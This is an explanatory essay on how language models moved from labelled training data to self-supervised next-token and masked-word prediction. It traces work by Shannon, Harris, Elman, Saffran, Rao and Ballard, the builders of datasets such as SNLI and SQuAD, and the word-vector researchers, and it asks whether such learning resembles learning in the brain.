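# From labelled data to self-supervised learning in language AI, and whether it resembles learning in the brain

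## Labelled data, self-supervision and what resembling the brain could mean

Language AI sorts, translates and writes text, and answers questions about it. Until about 2018, engineers mostly trained a separate system for each task, on examples that people had labelled with the right answers. Since then, developers have first trained a model to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text, and then adapted it to particular tasks. This change has encouraged comparisons with human learning. Children hear a great deal of speech and get few explicit answers, so some prominent researchers have argued that humans learn by prediction too. Whether they are right depends on which feature of learning one compares, and distinguishing those features requires a few ideas from machine learning.

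### One film review as training material

A company that wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones can pay someone to read a review such as "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and write "positive" beside it. That answer is a label, and training a model to reproduce labels is supervised learning. The whole sentence provides only one training example, and a person has to read it first. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, had about 67,000 labelled examples in the version that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used in *BERT* to test their language model of that name.

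A model can also learn from the review without anyone labelling it. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; BERT's vocabulary has 30,000. Common English words are usually one token each, but other languages generally need more tokens per word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. If the words and the full stop are one token each, the review has nine tokens, and every token after the first can serve as the correct answer when the model predicts the next token from the text before it.

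| Kind of training | What the model receives | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment label | The plot drags but the acting is superb. | positive | a person who read the review |
| Next token | The | plot | the review |
| Next token | The plot | drags | the review |
| Next token | The plot drags but the acting is | superb | the review |
| Masked word | The plot drags but the ____ is superb. | acting | the review |

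Next-token prediction turns the sentence into eight training examples, three of which the table shows. The model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Masked-word prediction hides some words, and the model predicts them using the text on both sides. BERT's training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, which is one or two in a review of this length. It blanks out most of the chosen tokens, replaces a tenth of them with random tokens and leaves another tenth unchanged, because the blanks will not occur when people later use the model.

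Both methods are forms of self-supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict one part of the data from another, so the correct answers come from the data itself. Meta AI's essay *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Ishan Misra and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, extends the idea beyond text, for instance to predicting the next frames of a video from the earlier ones.

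Some of the eight examples are more instructive than others. Guessing "plot" after "The" has little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, while guessing "superb" is more closely related to it, because "but" after "drags" makes praise more likely than another complaint. A model that uses this pattern has learned something about opinions without being told that opinions are of interest.

### From a wrong guess to a better model

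A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33, with the rest spread over other tokens. Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how bad such a prediction was once the true next token is known.

The usual choice starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the model gave "acting" a probability of 0.25, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If it gave "superb" only 0.01, the surprisal is 6.6 bits. A token that the model had predicted with certainty would cost nothing. The cross-entropy loss is the average over the T tokens that the model had to predict:

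loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token that occurred | its context)

The average for the two tokens just mentioned is (2 + 6.6)/2 = 4.3 bits. Only the probability of the true token enters the sum, so how the model divided the remaining probability among wrong answers has no direct effect. The logarithm makes the penalty for confident mistakes large. Lowering the probability of the true token from 0.01 to 0.001 adds another 3.3 bits to the sum.

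A model that assigned equal probability to each of 30,000 tokens would have an average loss of 14.9 bits per token. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of unpublished books. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so the model's loss was about 4.2 bits per token, the same uncertainty as choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens.

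The loss measures the model's error, and gradient descent uses it to adjust the numbers that make up the model, called parameters. The larger version of BERT has 340 million. Suppose that raising one parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002. The slope is then 2, so the training program lowers the parameter by a small multiple of the slope, say 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. It adjusts every other parameter in the same way, each according to its own slope, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. In lecture slides, LeCun compares this to descending a mountain in fog by always taking the steepest way down, except that each example gives only a noisy estimate of which way that is.

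Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. It starts with the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer towards the input, working out how much each connection contributed. One could also find the slopes by changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the model, but for BERT that would take 340 million runs per step. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, during training the program discards the prediction for each position and supplies the true text before the model predicts the next token, so wrong predictions don't affect later ones.

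Between input and output, the model encodes each token as a list of numbers, called its representation. The list has 768 entries in the first GPT and in the smaller BERT. Training determines these numbers by adjusting the parameters that produce them to reduce the loss. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "sweet" is close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "soup". In models like BERT and GPT, the list also depends on the surrounding text, so "acting" has one representation in the film review and another in "the acting mayor".

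Training a model on one task and using it for another is worthwhile because the representations it learns can be reused. Pretraining is the first, general stage of training and is usually self-supervised. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. To train BERT to judge film reviews, Devlin and colleagues added a small new output layer to the pretrained network and continued training all of its parameters on the labelled sentences. Starting from the pretrained model, each of their results took at most an hour on a single one of Google's specialised processors. Fine-tuning still used human labels, but by then the model already had usable representations of English.

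### Why "unsupervised" became "self-supervised"

In 2018, the people who built these models called the first stage of training unsupervised rather than self-supervised. Radford and colleagues wrote of "unsupervised pre-training", and Devlin and colleagues described masked-word prediction as one of two "unsupervised tasks". LeCun's talks show that only the name changed. In the abstract of *Predictive Learning*, his 2016 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he promised a general formulation of "unsupervised learning". A slide in *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) compares kinds of learning to the parts of a cake. One part is "Unsupervised/Predictive Learning", in which the machine "predicts any part of its input for any observed part". The later version in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) changes the heading to "Self-Supervised Learning" but keeps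 the description word for word. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the new slide to a conference that February and reports that LeCun was coming to favour the term the year before.

*Self-supervised Learning* (2020), a survey, traces the term "self-supervised" to robotics, so LeCun did not coin it. In robotics, one sensor's readings can label another's. For example, a range-finder can tell a camera system how far away an object is. *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (Ozbulak, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on images, finds that most papers before 2020 use "unsupervised" and most later ones use "self-supervised". It also finds that several methods now regarded as pioneering examples of self-supervision were first called unsupervised.

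The argument for the name "self-supervised" is that "unsupervised" suggests there are no right answers, when in fact there is one for every token. TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020) quotes LeCun as preferring the new name because the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning". *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) writes supervised learning as minimising the average of L(f(x), y), where x is the example, f(x) the model's output, y the label and L the loss. For self-supervised learning, it replaces y with s(x), an answer that a program computes from the example itself, and keeps the rest of the formula the same. Next-token prediction is thus a classification task like the sentiment task, but with tens of thousands of classes instead of two. Radford and colleagues accordingly use the same kind of formula to train GPT, a sum of log-probabilities, for next tokens in pretraining and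 for labels in fine-tuning.

Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, argues that the new name was unnecessary. A standard textbook definition already counts learning as supervised when a program has collected the answers automatically, and on this view "self-supervised" is closer to a brand than to a category. This seems right as a point about the algorithm. The distinction still matters because of cost, since the supply of labels is limited by how fast people can write them, while text supplies its own answers. Learning without labels still involves human guidance, because people wrote the text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that text from the web includes lists of questions with answers, translations, and documents alongside their summaries. A model can learn from these even though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

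### Four questions about brains

LeCun also wrote in his 2017 slides that most human and animal learning is unsupervised, and in his 2019 slides he called brains "prediction machines". Claims like these can mean at least four different things.

One question is about the *objective*, namely whether the brain learns by reducing errors in its predictions. A language model's designers specify its loss, but researchers have to infer from behaviour and recordings whether the brain has anything similar.

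Another question is whether a model's *representations* resemble the brain's, meaning that passages the model encodes in similar ways also produce similar patterns of brain activity in a reader or listener. It concerns the result of learning, so researchers can study it in adults without knowing how those adults learned language.

A third possible resemblance is in the *learning mechanism*, which has to change the right connections by the right amount after an error. Models use backpropagation for this, but many neuroscientists doubt that neurons could carry it out in its standard form. The term "neural network" is not evidence either way. Jurafsky and Martin keep it "only for historical reasons" and say that modern language networks no longer draw on their early biological inspiration.

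Finally, language models and children differ in the amount and kind of input they receive. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. No child hears anything close to that much language, but children receive much else besides words. Hernandez-Garcia stresses that people receive sights, sounds and smells together, that they handle objects, and that parents point at things and name them. This pointing and naming looks much like labelling, though it is irregular, and it counts against the idea that children learn with no supervision at all.

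A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another, as two simple programs show. Suppose a collection of reviews contains the word "film" 120 times, and "was" comes next in 30 of those cases. A program that only counts will give "was" a probability of 30/120 = 0.25 after "film". For any predictor that uses only the preceding word, the observed frequencies are the probabilities that minimise the cross-entropy loss on that collection. If a neural network is trained on the same reviews, again with only the preceding word as input, gradient descent will bring it close to the same 0.25, given enough parameters and time. The two programs share an objective and an input and make nearly the same predictions, but the network learned by backpropagation and the other program by keeping a tally. Their representations also differ. The tally has separate rows for "film" and "movie" with nothing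 to connect them, whereas the network will probably encode the two words in similar ways.

Backpropagation can also train models with different objectives, such as a sentiment classifier and a next-token predictor, because objectives are, as LeCun puts it in another set of slides, "up to the designer". So even a close match between brain activity and a model's representations would not show that the brain predicts words, still less that it runs backpropagation.

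The same caution applies to an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that LeCun quoted in 2017. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting all the synapses by experience would take about 10⁵ pieces of information per second. Hinton concludes that most learning must be unsupervised, because only the senses deliver data at that rate and no teacher supplies nearly that many answers. This is a good reason to doubt that labels could be enough. It is a weaker argument for prediction, since the brain might use sensory data in other ways, and it holds only if experience has to set most of the synapses. Hernandez-Garcia, following the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, holds that genes encode a large part of the brain's wiring, which would leave less for experience to set. Even if Hinton's argument is sound, it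 covers only where the information comes from and doesn't explain how a synapse would use it.

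## Early work on learning by prediction, 1948 to 1999

Researchers in several fields studied prediction in language and in the brain long before anyone could train a large model on unlabelled text. In his 1948 theory of communication, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter that the most efficient code would need. Entropy is also the average surprisal of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, so no model's cross-entropy loss can stay below it in the long run.

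Tables of letter frequencies allow a rough estimate. With 26 letters and the space, a predictor that knows only the alphabet has an uncertainty of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per letter. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03 bits, also knowing the preceding letter lowers it to 3.32, and knowing the preceding two lowers it to 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he turned to people, who have "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language" without having counted letters.

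### Guessing the next letter

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, asked a reader to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. In the simplest version, the reader had one guess per letter, and the experimenter supplied the correct letter after a wrong guess. In one passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters (69%) correctly. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text can continue in more ways.

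For his estimate, Shannon had the reader guess each letter until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. He used a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the reader consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a further test, the reader knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100.

These counts contain the same information as the text. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order and could recover every letter from the counts alone. As an invented example, if the reader needed one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, the entropy of those percentages would be 1.02 bits per letter. This is an upper limit on the entropy of the text because it ignores any pattern in the order of the counts.

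The lower limit comes from the most predictable mixture of cases that could have produced the same percentages. In that mixture, 70% of letters are certain, 10% are equally likely to be either of two letters, and 20% are equally likely to be any of four. These letters carry 0, 1 and 2 bits respectively, which averages 0.5. The true value then lies between 0.5 and 1.02 bits.

Shannon's counts gave a lower limit of 0.6 bits per letter and an upper limit of 1.3 when the reader knew 100 letters. Both limits are uncertain. The upper limit rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the reader had six preceding letters instead of five, although extra context can't make the next letter harder for an ideal predictor. Shannon attributed this rise to sampling error. The proof of the lower limit also assumes ideal guessing, which people only approximate. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game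 Simulation*, by Mahoney, later used computer models of known entropy to calibrate the method and concluded that the true figure is 1.1 bits or less.

Shannon's experiment measured what an adult reader already knew, but did not show how the reader had learned it. *The Objective Wars*, an online history of training objectives, points out that Shannon trained nothing and used prediction only as a measuring tool. The reader could also predict backwards, getting 66 first guesses right when guessing the letter before a known stretch of text, compared with 70 when guessing forwards.

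The same history describes a counterpart to masked-word prediction called the "cloze" test. In 1953 Wilson Taylor, a graduate student in communications, replaced every fifth word of a passage with a blank and measured how hard the passage was by the share of blanks that readers filled in correctly. The BERT paper cites this test.

### Words and their neighbours

Meanwhile, linguists were asking how much of a language's structure they could recover from such regularities. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. His example was "oculist", which occurs in almost the same sentences as "eye-doctor" but shares far fewer with "lawyer". The table illustrates this with invented counts of how often each word appears near four others.

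| | eyes | glasses | court | appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| eye-doctor | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| lawyer | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Researchers today often compare two rows using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the counts are proportional and 0 when the words share no neighbours. The cosine is 0.99 for "oculist" and "eye-doctor" and 0.19 for "oculist" and "lawyer". Harris proposed that differences in meaning between words correspond roughly to differences in their neighbours. The table can also be used to make crude predictions of a word's neighbours, and words with similar rows give similar predictions.

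Harris also looked for boundaries by counting, after each sound in an utterance, how many different sounds came next in all recorded utterances that began the same way. A word or a meaningful part of a word probably ends where that number peaks, and Shannon's reader had also guessed wrong more often at these points.

The British linguist J. R. Firth reached a similar view independently, and in 1957 wrote the line that textbooks still quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show an important difference between the two theories. Harris drew on Shannon and wanted to describe a language completely from its forms, without using meaning. Firth came to linguistics through anthropology, and for him a word's context included the people and objects present when someone used it. A model trained only on text gets Harris's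 kind of context but little of Firth's.

Harris also wrote that speakers are in much the same position as the linguist, since they have heard many utterances, notice partial similarities among them and form new ones along the same lines. But he considered it a separate factual question whether the structure a linguist finds exists in speakers' heads. His student Noam Chomsky rejected statistical learning as an account of grammar, and the approach lost ground for decades. When researchers took it up again in the 1990s, most of the papers that turned word counts into lists of numbers cited neither Harris nor Firth, according to Brunila and LaViolette.

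### Elman's network

By the late 1980s researchers could use backpropagation to train networks with internal layers, so they could test whether a network that only predicts would discover word boundaries and word classes. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave such a network a simple memory. At each step the network receives the current word and a copy of its internal values from the previous step. Those values reflect earlier words, so the network can retain a trace of the sentence so far. It then predicts the next word and learns from its errors by backpropagation.

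Elman first tried this with letters. He joined 200 sentences, built from 15 words, into a stream of 4,963 letters with no spaces. After ten passes through the stream, the network's error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, the same pattern Shannon had found. Elman concluded that the stream contains usable cues to word boundaries. He did not present the network as a model of how children acquire words, partly because, he wrote, "prediction is not the major goal of the language learner".

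For the better-known experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. It filled in templates such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food. The network received the resulting 27,354 words in one unbroken sequence, six times. Each word's code was a string of 31 digits with a single 1, in a different place for each word, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "smash".

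Several foods can follow "woman eat", so even a perfect learner could not reliably name the next word. Elman therefore compared the network's output with how often each possible next word occurred in the corpus, given the sentence so far. Those frequencies are the best prediction available, and the network came close to them, with an average cosine of 0.916 between the two.

At each step the network had 150 internal values. Elman averaged these for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the averages by similarity. Nobody had labelled the words by grammar or meaning, but the nouns separated from the verbs. Verbs that always take an object separated from those that never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included a group of foods and a group of breakable things.

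Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could mislead, because words of one category tend to follow similar words and their averages could look alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by grouping all the individual occurrences, and every one fell in the branch of its own word. In another test, he froze the connections and replaced "man" everywhere with "zog", a word whose code the network had never received. "Zog" took the same place in the grouping that "man" had held. The network could not have learned anything about the new code, so the preceding words must have determined its place.

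A more serious limit is the corpus. The templates came from the same categories that Elman later found in the network, and almost nothing else determined which words went together. Ordinary English is far less regular. The network also had no access to what the words refer to. Elman quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared this to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. The experiment does show that next-word prediction can be enough to produce grammatical categories, and even some categories of meaning, when word order reflects them.

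Related work used harder material. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained Elman's design on strings from a small formal grammar, which it could learn to recognise perfectly. Elman (1991) moved on to sentences with singular and plural nouns and relative clauses, and examined which categories of word the network predicted after "boy" and after "boys".

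### Infants and invented words

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants must find the boundaries without them. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can do this from the probabilities of syllables alone. The infants heard a speech synthesiser repeat four invented words in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without pauses. In one version of the language, the words were "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi".

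The transitional probability from one syllable to the next is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first syllable occurs. For example, if "golatu" accounts for 45 of the 180 words in the stream, "go" is followed by "la" all 45 times, so the probability is 45/45 = 1. The same holds from "la" to "tu". No word occurs twice in a row, so "tu" is followed by the first syllable of one of the other three words, each with a probability of about 15/45 = 0.33. This drop from 1 to 0.33 is the only sign that the word has ended.

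After the two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable strings one at a time, each repeated for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. Some were words of the language. Others were "part-words" such as "pigola", which joins the end of "daropi" to the beginning of "golatu". The infants had heard "pigola" in the stream, but the probability of "go" following "pi" was only 0.33. The 24 infants listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to words for 6.77 seconds, a statistically significant difference. In another experiment, 24 infants listened longer to strings whose syllables had never occurred in that order (8.85 seconds) than to words (7.97 seconds). Infants often attend longer to what is new, so both results suggest that the words had become familiar.

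The part-words were also rarer than the words, however, and the infants might simply have noticed that. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), the same researchers tested infants on words and part-words that had occurred equally often and differed only in their transitional probabilities. The infants still told them apart. Aslin and Saffran write in *Statistical learning* (2025) that infants can also use simple frequency.

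In a commentary on the 1996 result, Bates and Elman connected it with neural networks. Critics had argued that infants have too little memory and attention to learn from statistics as networks do, but the infants' success after two minutes of listening made that conclusion look premature. This seems fair, but the experiment shows only that infants distinguish familiar groups of syllables from less familiar ones. It doesn't show that they take "golatu" for a word with a meaning, or that they predict. In this language "go" is always followed by "la" and "la" is always preceded by "go", so an infant who only linked each syllable to the one before it would have done equally well. An infant can also be sensitive to a probability without learning it from errors in prediction.

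Speech contains endlessly many statistics that a learner could track, and Aslin and Saffran hold that this kind of learning works only if evolved or previously learned biases narrow the choice. They still regard the learning as unsupervised, since the infants got neither rewards nor labels. They also compare infants with large language models, on the grounds that both learn from every encounter. However, a language model ordinarily does this only during training, not once people are using it.

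### Predictive coding in vision

In 1951 Shannon also sketched a way to use prediction to shorten messages. If the sender and receiver have identical predictors, which he imagined as twins, the sender can leave out everything the receiver would guess correctly. Neuroscientists later applied similar reasoning to the eye. Neighbouring points of an image usually have similar brightness, so a cell can send less by signalling only how a point differs from its surroundings. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard extended the idea to the visual cortex, and most later work on predictive coding starts from their model.

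The model has several levels. Each level holds an estimate of what is in the image and uses it to predict the activity of the level below. Connections running down carry the predictions. Connections running up carry only the errors, meaning the part of the lower level's activity that the prediction missed. At the bottom, if I is the list of brightness values in a patch of the image, r the activity of the neurons and U the strengths of their connections, then in the simplest version:

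prediction = U × r

error = I − U × r

An error first changes the neurons' activities, within the time it takes to perceive one image, and then more slowly changes the connections. Suppose a point has brightness 10, the connection strength is 2 and the neuron's activity is 4, so the prediction is 8 and the error is 2. The activity rises to reduce the error. An activity of 5 would remove it entirely, but the level above also predicts what the activity should be, and this may keep it below 5. If the activity settles at 4.5, an error of 1 remains. The connection then changes in proportion to the error times the activity. With a learning rate of 0.01, it grows by 0.01 × 1 × 4.5 = 0.045, so the same activity will next time predict 9.2 instead of 9. The full rule also includes a small decay that keeps connections from growing too large. The rule uses only information available at the connection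 itself, which is why others later proposed predictive coding as a substitute for backpropagation.

Rao and Ballard trained the model on several thousand patches from five photographs of natural scenes. The lowest level of neurons came to respond to edges and bars at particular angles, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Some of those cells respond strongly to a short bar but weakly or not at all to a longer one, and the model reproduced this too. In natural scenes a short stretch of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the upper level predicts a long bar well and leaves little error to signal. Of the model's 32 error-signalling neurons, 28 behaved this way, but only five still did when Rao and Ballard cut the connections from the upper level.

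Rao and Ballard had not fitted the model to recordings from these cells, which makes the resemblance more impressive. But the resemblance shows only that predictive coding could produce such responses. As they acknowledged, inhibition between neurons in the same area might also produce them, and their own equations can be rewritten to replace some of the feedback with this kind of inhibition.

Prediction in Rao and Ballard's model also differs from prediction in a language model. The upper level predicts activity that is already present in the level below. Rao and Ballard described extra connections that would predict the next moment, but they left these out of their simulations, which used still images. Elman's network predicts the next word, as GPT does. Its error arises only at the output, where the prediction is compared with the actual next word, and its layers pass on their full representations,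 whereas Rao and Ballard's levels send up only what the prediction missed. A brain could use either kind of prediction without the other. It might predict upcoming words and still send complete signals from one area to the next, so the many recorded brain responses to unexpected words would not by themselves confirm Rao and Ballard's scheme.

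## Training on labelled text and the first uses of unlabelled text, 1993 to 2017

While linguists and psychologists studied prediction, engineers building language systems mostly relied on labels. For each task, they set aside some labelled examples as a test set, trained a new model on the rest, usually from random starting values, and reported the share of the test set it got right. In older systems, people also chose which properties of a sentence, called features, the model could use. *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (Collobert and Weston, 2008) describes how researchers designed a large set of features by hand for each task, mainly by trial and error.

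### Three labelled collections

Between 1989 and 1992, a team at the University of Pennsylvania built the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English text with grammatical labels. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) reports 4.9 million words labelled by part of speech, such as adjective or plural noun. The annotators also marked how 2.9 million of these words group into phrases and clauses.

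A program proposed the labels and people corrected them. For example, the program labelled "up" in "buck up nervous newcomers" as a preposition, and an annotator changed the label to particle because "up" belongs with the verb. In an early experiment, four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took 44 minutes per 1,000 words to label parts of speech from scratch and 20 minutes to correct the program's output. They disagreed on 7.2% of words when labelling from scratch and 4.1% when correcting. Marking sentence structure took longer. After three or four months of practice, the slower annotators corrected about 750 words per hour, and Marcus calculated that five people working three hours a day could finish 2.5 million words a year. At that rate, they would need 1,320 years to finish the 3.3 billion words used to pretrain BERT.

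Later projects replaced linguists with crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which about 2,500 crowdworkers helped build. Each example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction) if the premise is true.

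Each worker received a photo's caption as the premise, without the photo, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" for contradiction. The workers produced 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label about a tenth of these, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed.

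Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset by having crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answer to each in the text. This produced 107,785 questions. The pay was $9 an hour, so the questions for all 23,215 paragraphs cost about $14,000 if everyone kept to four minutes.

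In Rajpurkar and colleagues' test, a model has to find the stretch of text that answers a question, and its F1 score gives partial credit when its answer overlaps the right one. Their model used 180 million features and scored 51.0%, while people scored 86.8%. Within months, other researchers' neural networks reached about 70%. A large public test set let researchers compare such improvements directly, which made labelled collections central to the field.

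### Annotation artefacts

Agreement among annotators shows that the labels are mostly right, but a model may be able to reproduce many of them without understanding inference. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without their premises, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. The label depends on how the hypothesis relates to its premise, so a hypothesis such as "Some men are playing a sport" should give little help in predicting it. The classifier was nevertheless right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

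The explanation lies in how people write sentences to order. For entailments, SNLI's workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose, cause or adjective that the caption did not mention. For contradictions, they used "nobody" and "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their examples contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

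If "nobody" occurs in 100 hypotheses and 90 of them are contradictions, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be right 90% of the time on those hypotheses, without using the premise. Even the most predictive words in SNLI are fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine many such clues.

Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artefacts. The artefacts are a kind of shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the training data but fails on data collected differently. An ordinary test set doesn't expose this kind of shortcut, because the same workers wrote it under the same instructions as the training data. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then retrained three leading models that used both sentences. The best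 model scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on inference. This seems right, but the models had not learned only these clues. A model that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score zero on the hard examples, because they are the ones that classifier got wrong. The best model scored 72.7% on them, so it must have used something else, either the premise or subtler clues in the hypothesis.

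Removing the artefacts afterwards is difficult. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word evidence for the other two labels. The easy examples are also correct and often teach something useful, such as that a dog is an animal. Other inference datasets have the same problem as SNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

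Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a simple classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 64% on SNLI's test examples and 82% on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained patterns similar to those in the crowdworkers' hypotheses, but more regular.

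### Word vectors from unlabelled text

Engineers already had one use for unlabelled text. Speech recognisers and translation systems judged which sentences were likely using n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the preceding one or two. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, point out that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give "A dog was running in a room" almost as high a probability, because the words play similar roles. N-gram models cannot do this because they only count exact sequences of words.

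Like Elman, Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, but they used real text and a vocabulary of up to about 17,000 words. The network first looks up a list of numbers, called a word vector, for each of the last few words and joins the lists end to end into one long list x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

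y = b + U × tanh(d + H × x)

p(word i comes next) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Here H and U are tables of connection strengths, b and d are lists of constants, and tanh squeezes each internal value to between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the connection strengths, the constants and the word vectors. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, the network makes similar predictions after them, so what it learns from a sentence about a cat also affects its predictions about dogs.

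This also saves a great deal of space. A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows about 1.4 × 10²¹ five-word sequences. An n-gram program stores only the sequences that occur in its training text and uses shorter ones to estimate the rest. A network with 60 numbers per word and 50 internal units needs about 1.9 million parameters to give a probability for any five-word sequence. Bengio and colleagues' networks predicted better than the best n-gram models on two collections of text, but they were slow because each prediction required a score for every word in the vocabulary.

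Bengio and colleagues wanted good predictions. Collobert and Weston wanted good word vectors that they could use for other tasks, so they chose an easier objective. Their program took short windows of text from Wikipedia and made a false copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. The network gave each window a score f, and the loss for a pair was:

loss = max(0, 1 − f(real window) + f(false window))

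If the real window scores 2.0 and the false one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. Once the real window scores at least 1 higher, the loss is zero and that pair no longer changes the network's weights. The network doesn't need to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it can use the words on both sides of the target word. Like next-token prediction, this is self-supervised learning, because the program that replaces the word can label the two windows automatically.

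Collobert and Weston trained a network on this task and several labelled ones, including parts of speech, names, and semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence). At each step, the program picked a task and one example of it, then adjusted the network for that task. The tasks had separate upper layers but shared the word vectors, so the network could use what it learned from Wikipedia when labelling semantic roles. This combined training improved on the best earlier results for semantic roles without using hand-made features. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues developed the approach into a freely available program for labelling text.

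Word vectors became standard equipment after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec. It leaves out the internal layer of Bengio's network, which makes it fast enough for billions of words. One version averages the vectors of the words in a fixed window and predicts the word in the middle, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) describes. The other version, skip-gram, predicts each neighbour from the middle word. With a window of two words on each side, the word "acting" in "The plot drags but the acting is superb" gives four training examples, whose answers are "but", "the", "is" and "superb". Each word has one vector v for its use as the middle word and another, u, for its use as a neighbour:

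p(neighbour o | middle word c) = exp(u_o · v_c) / Σ_w exp(u_w · v_c)

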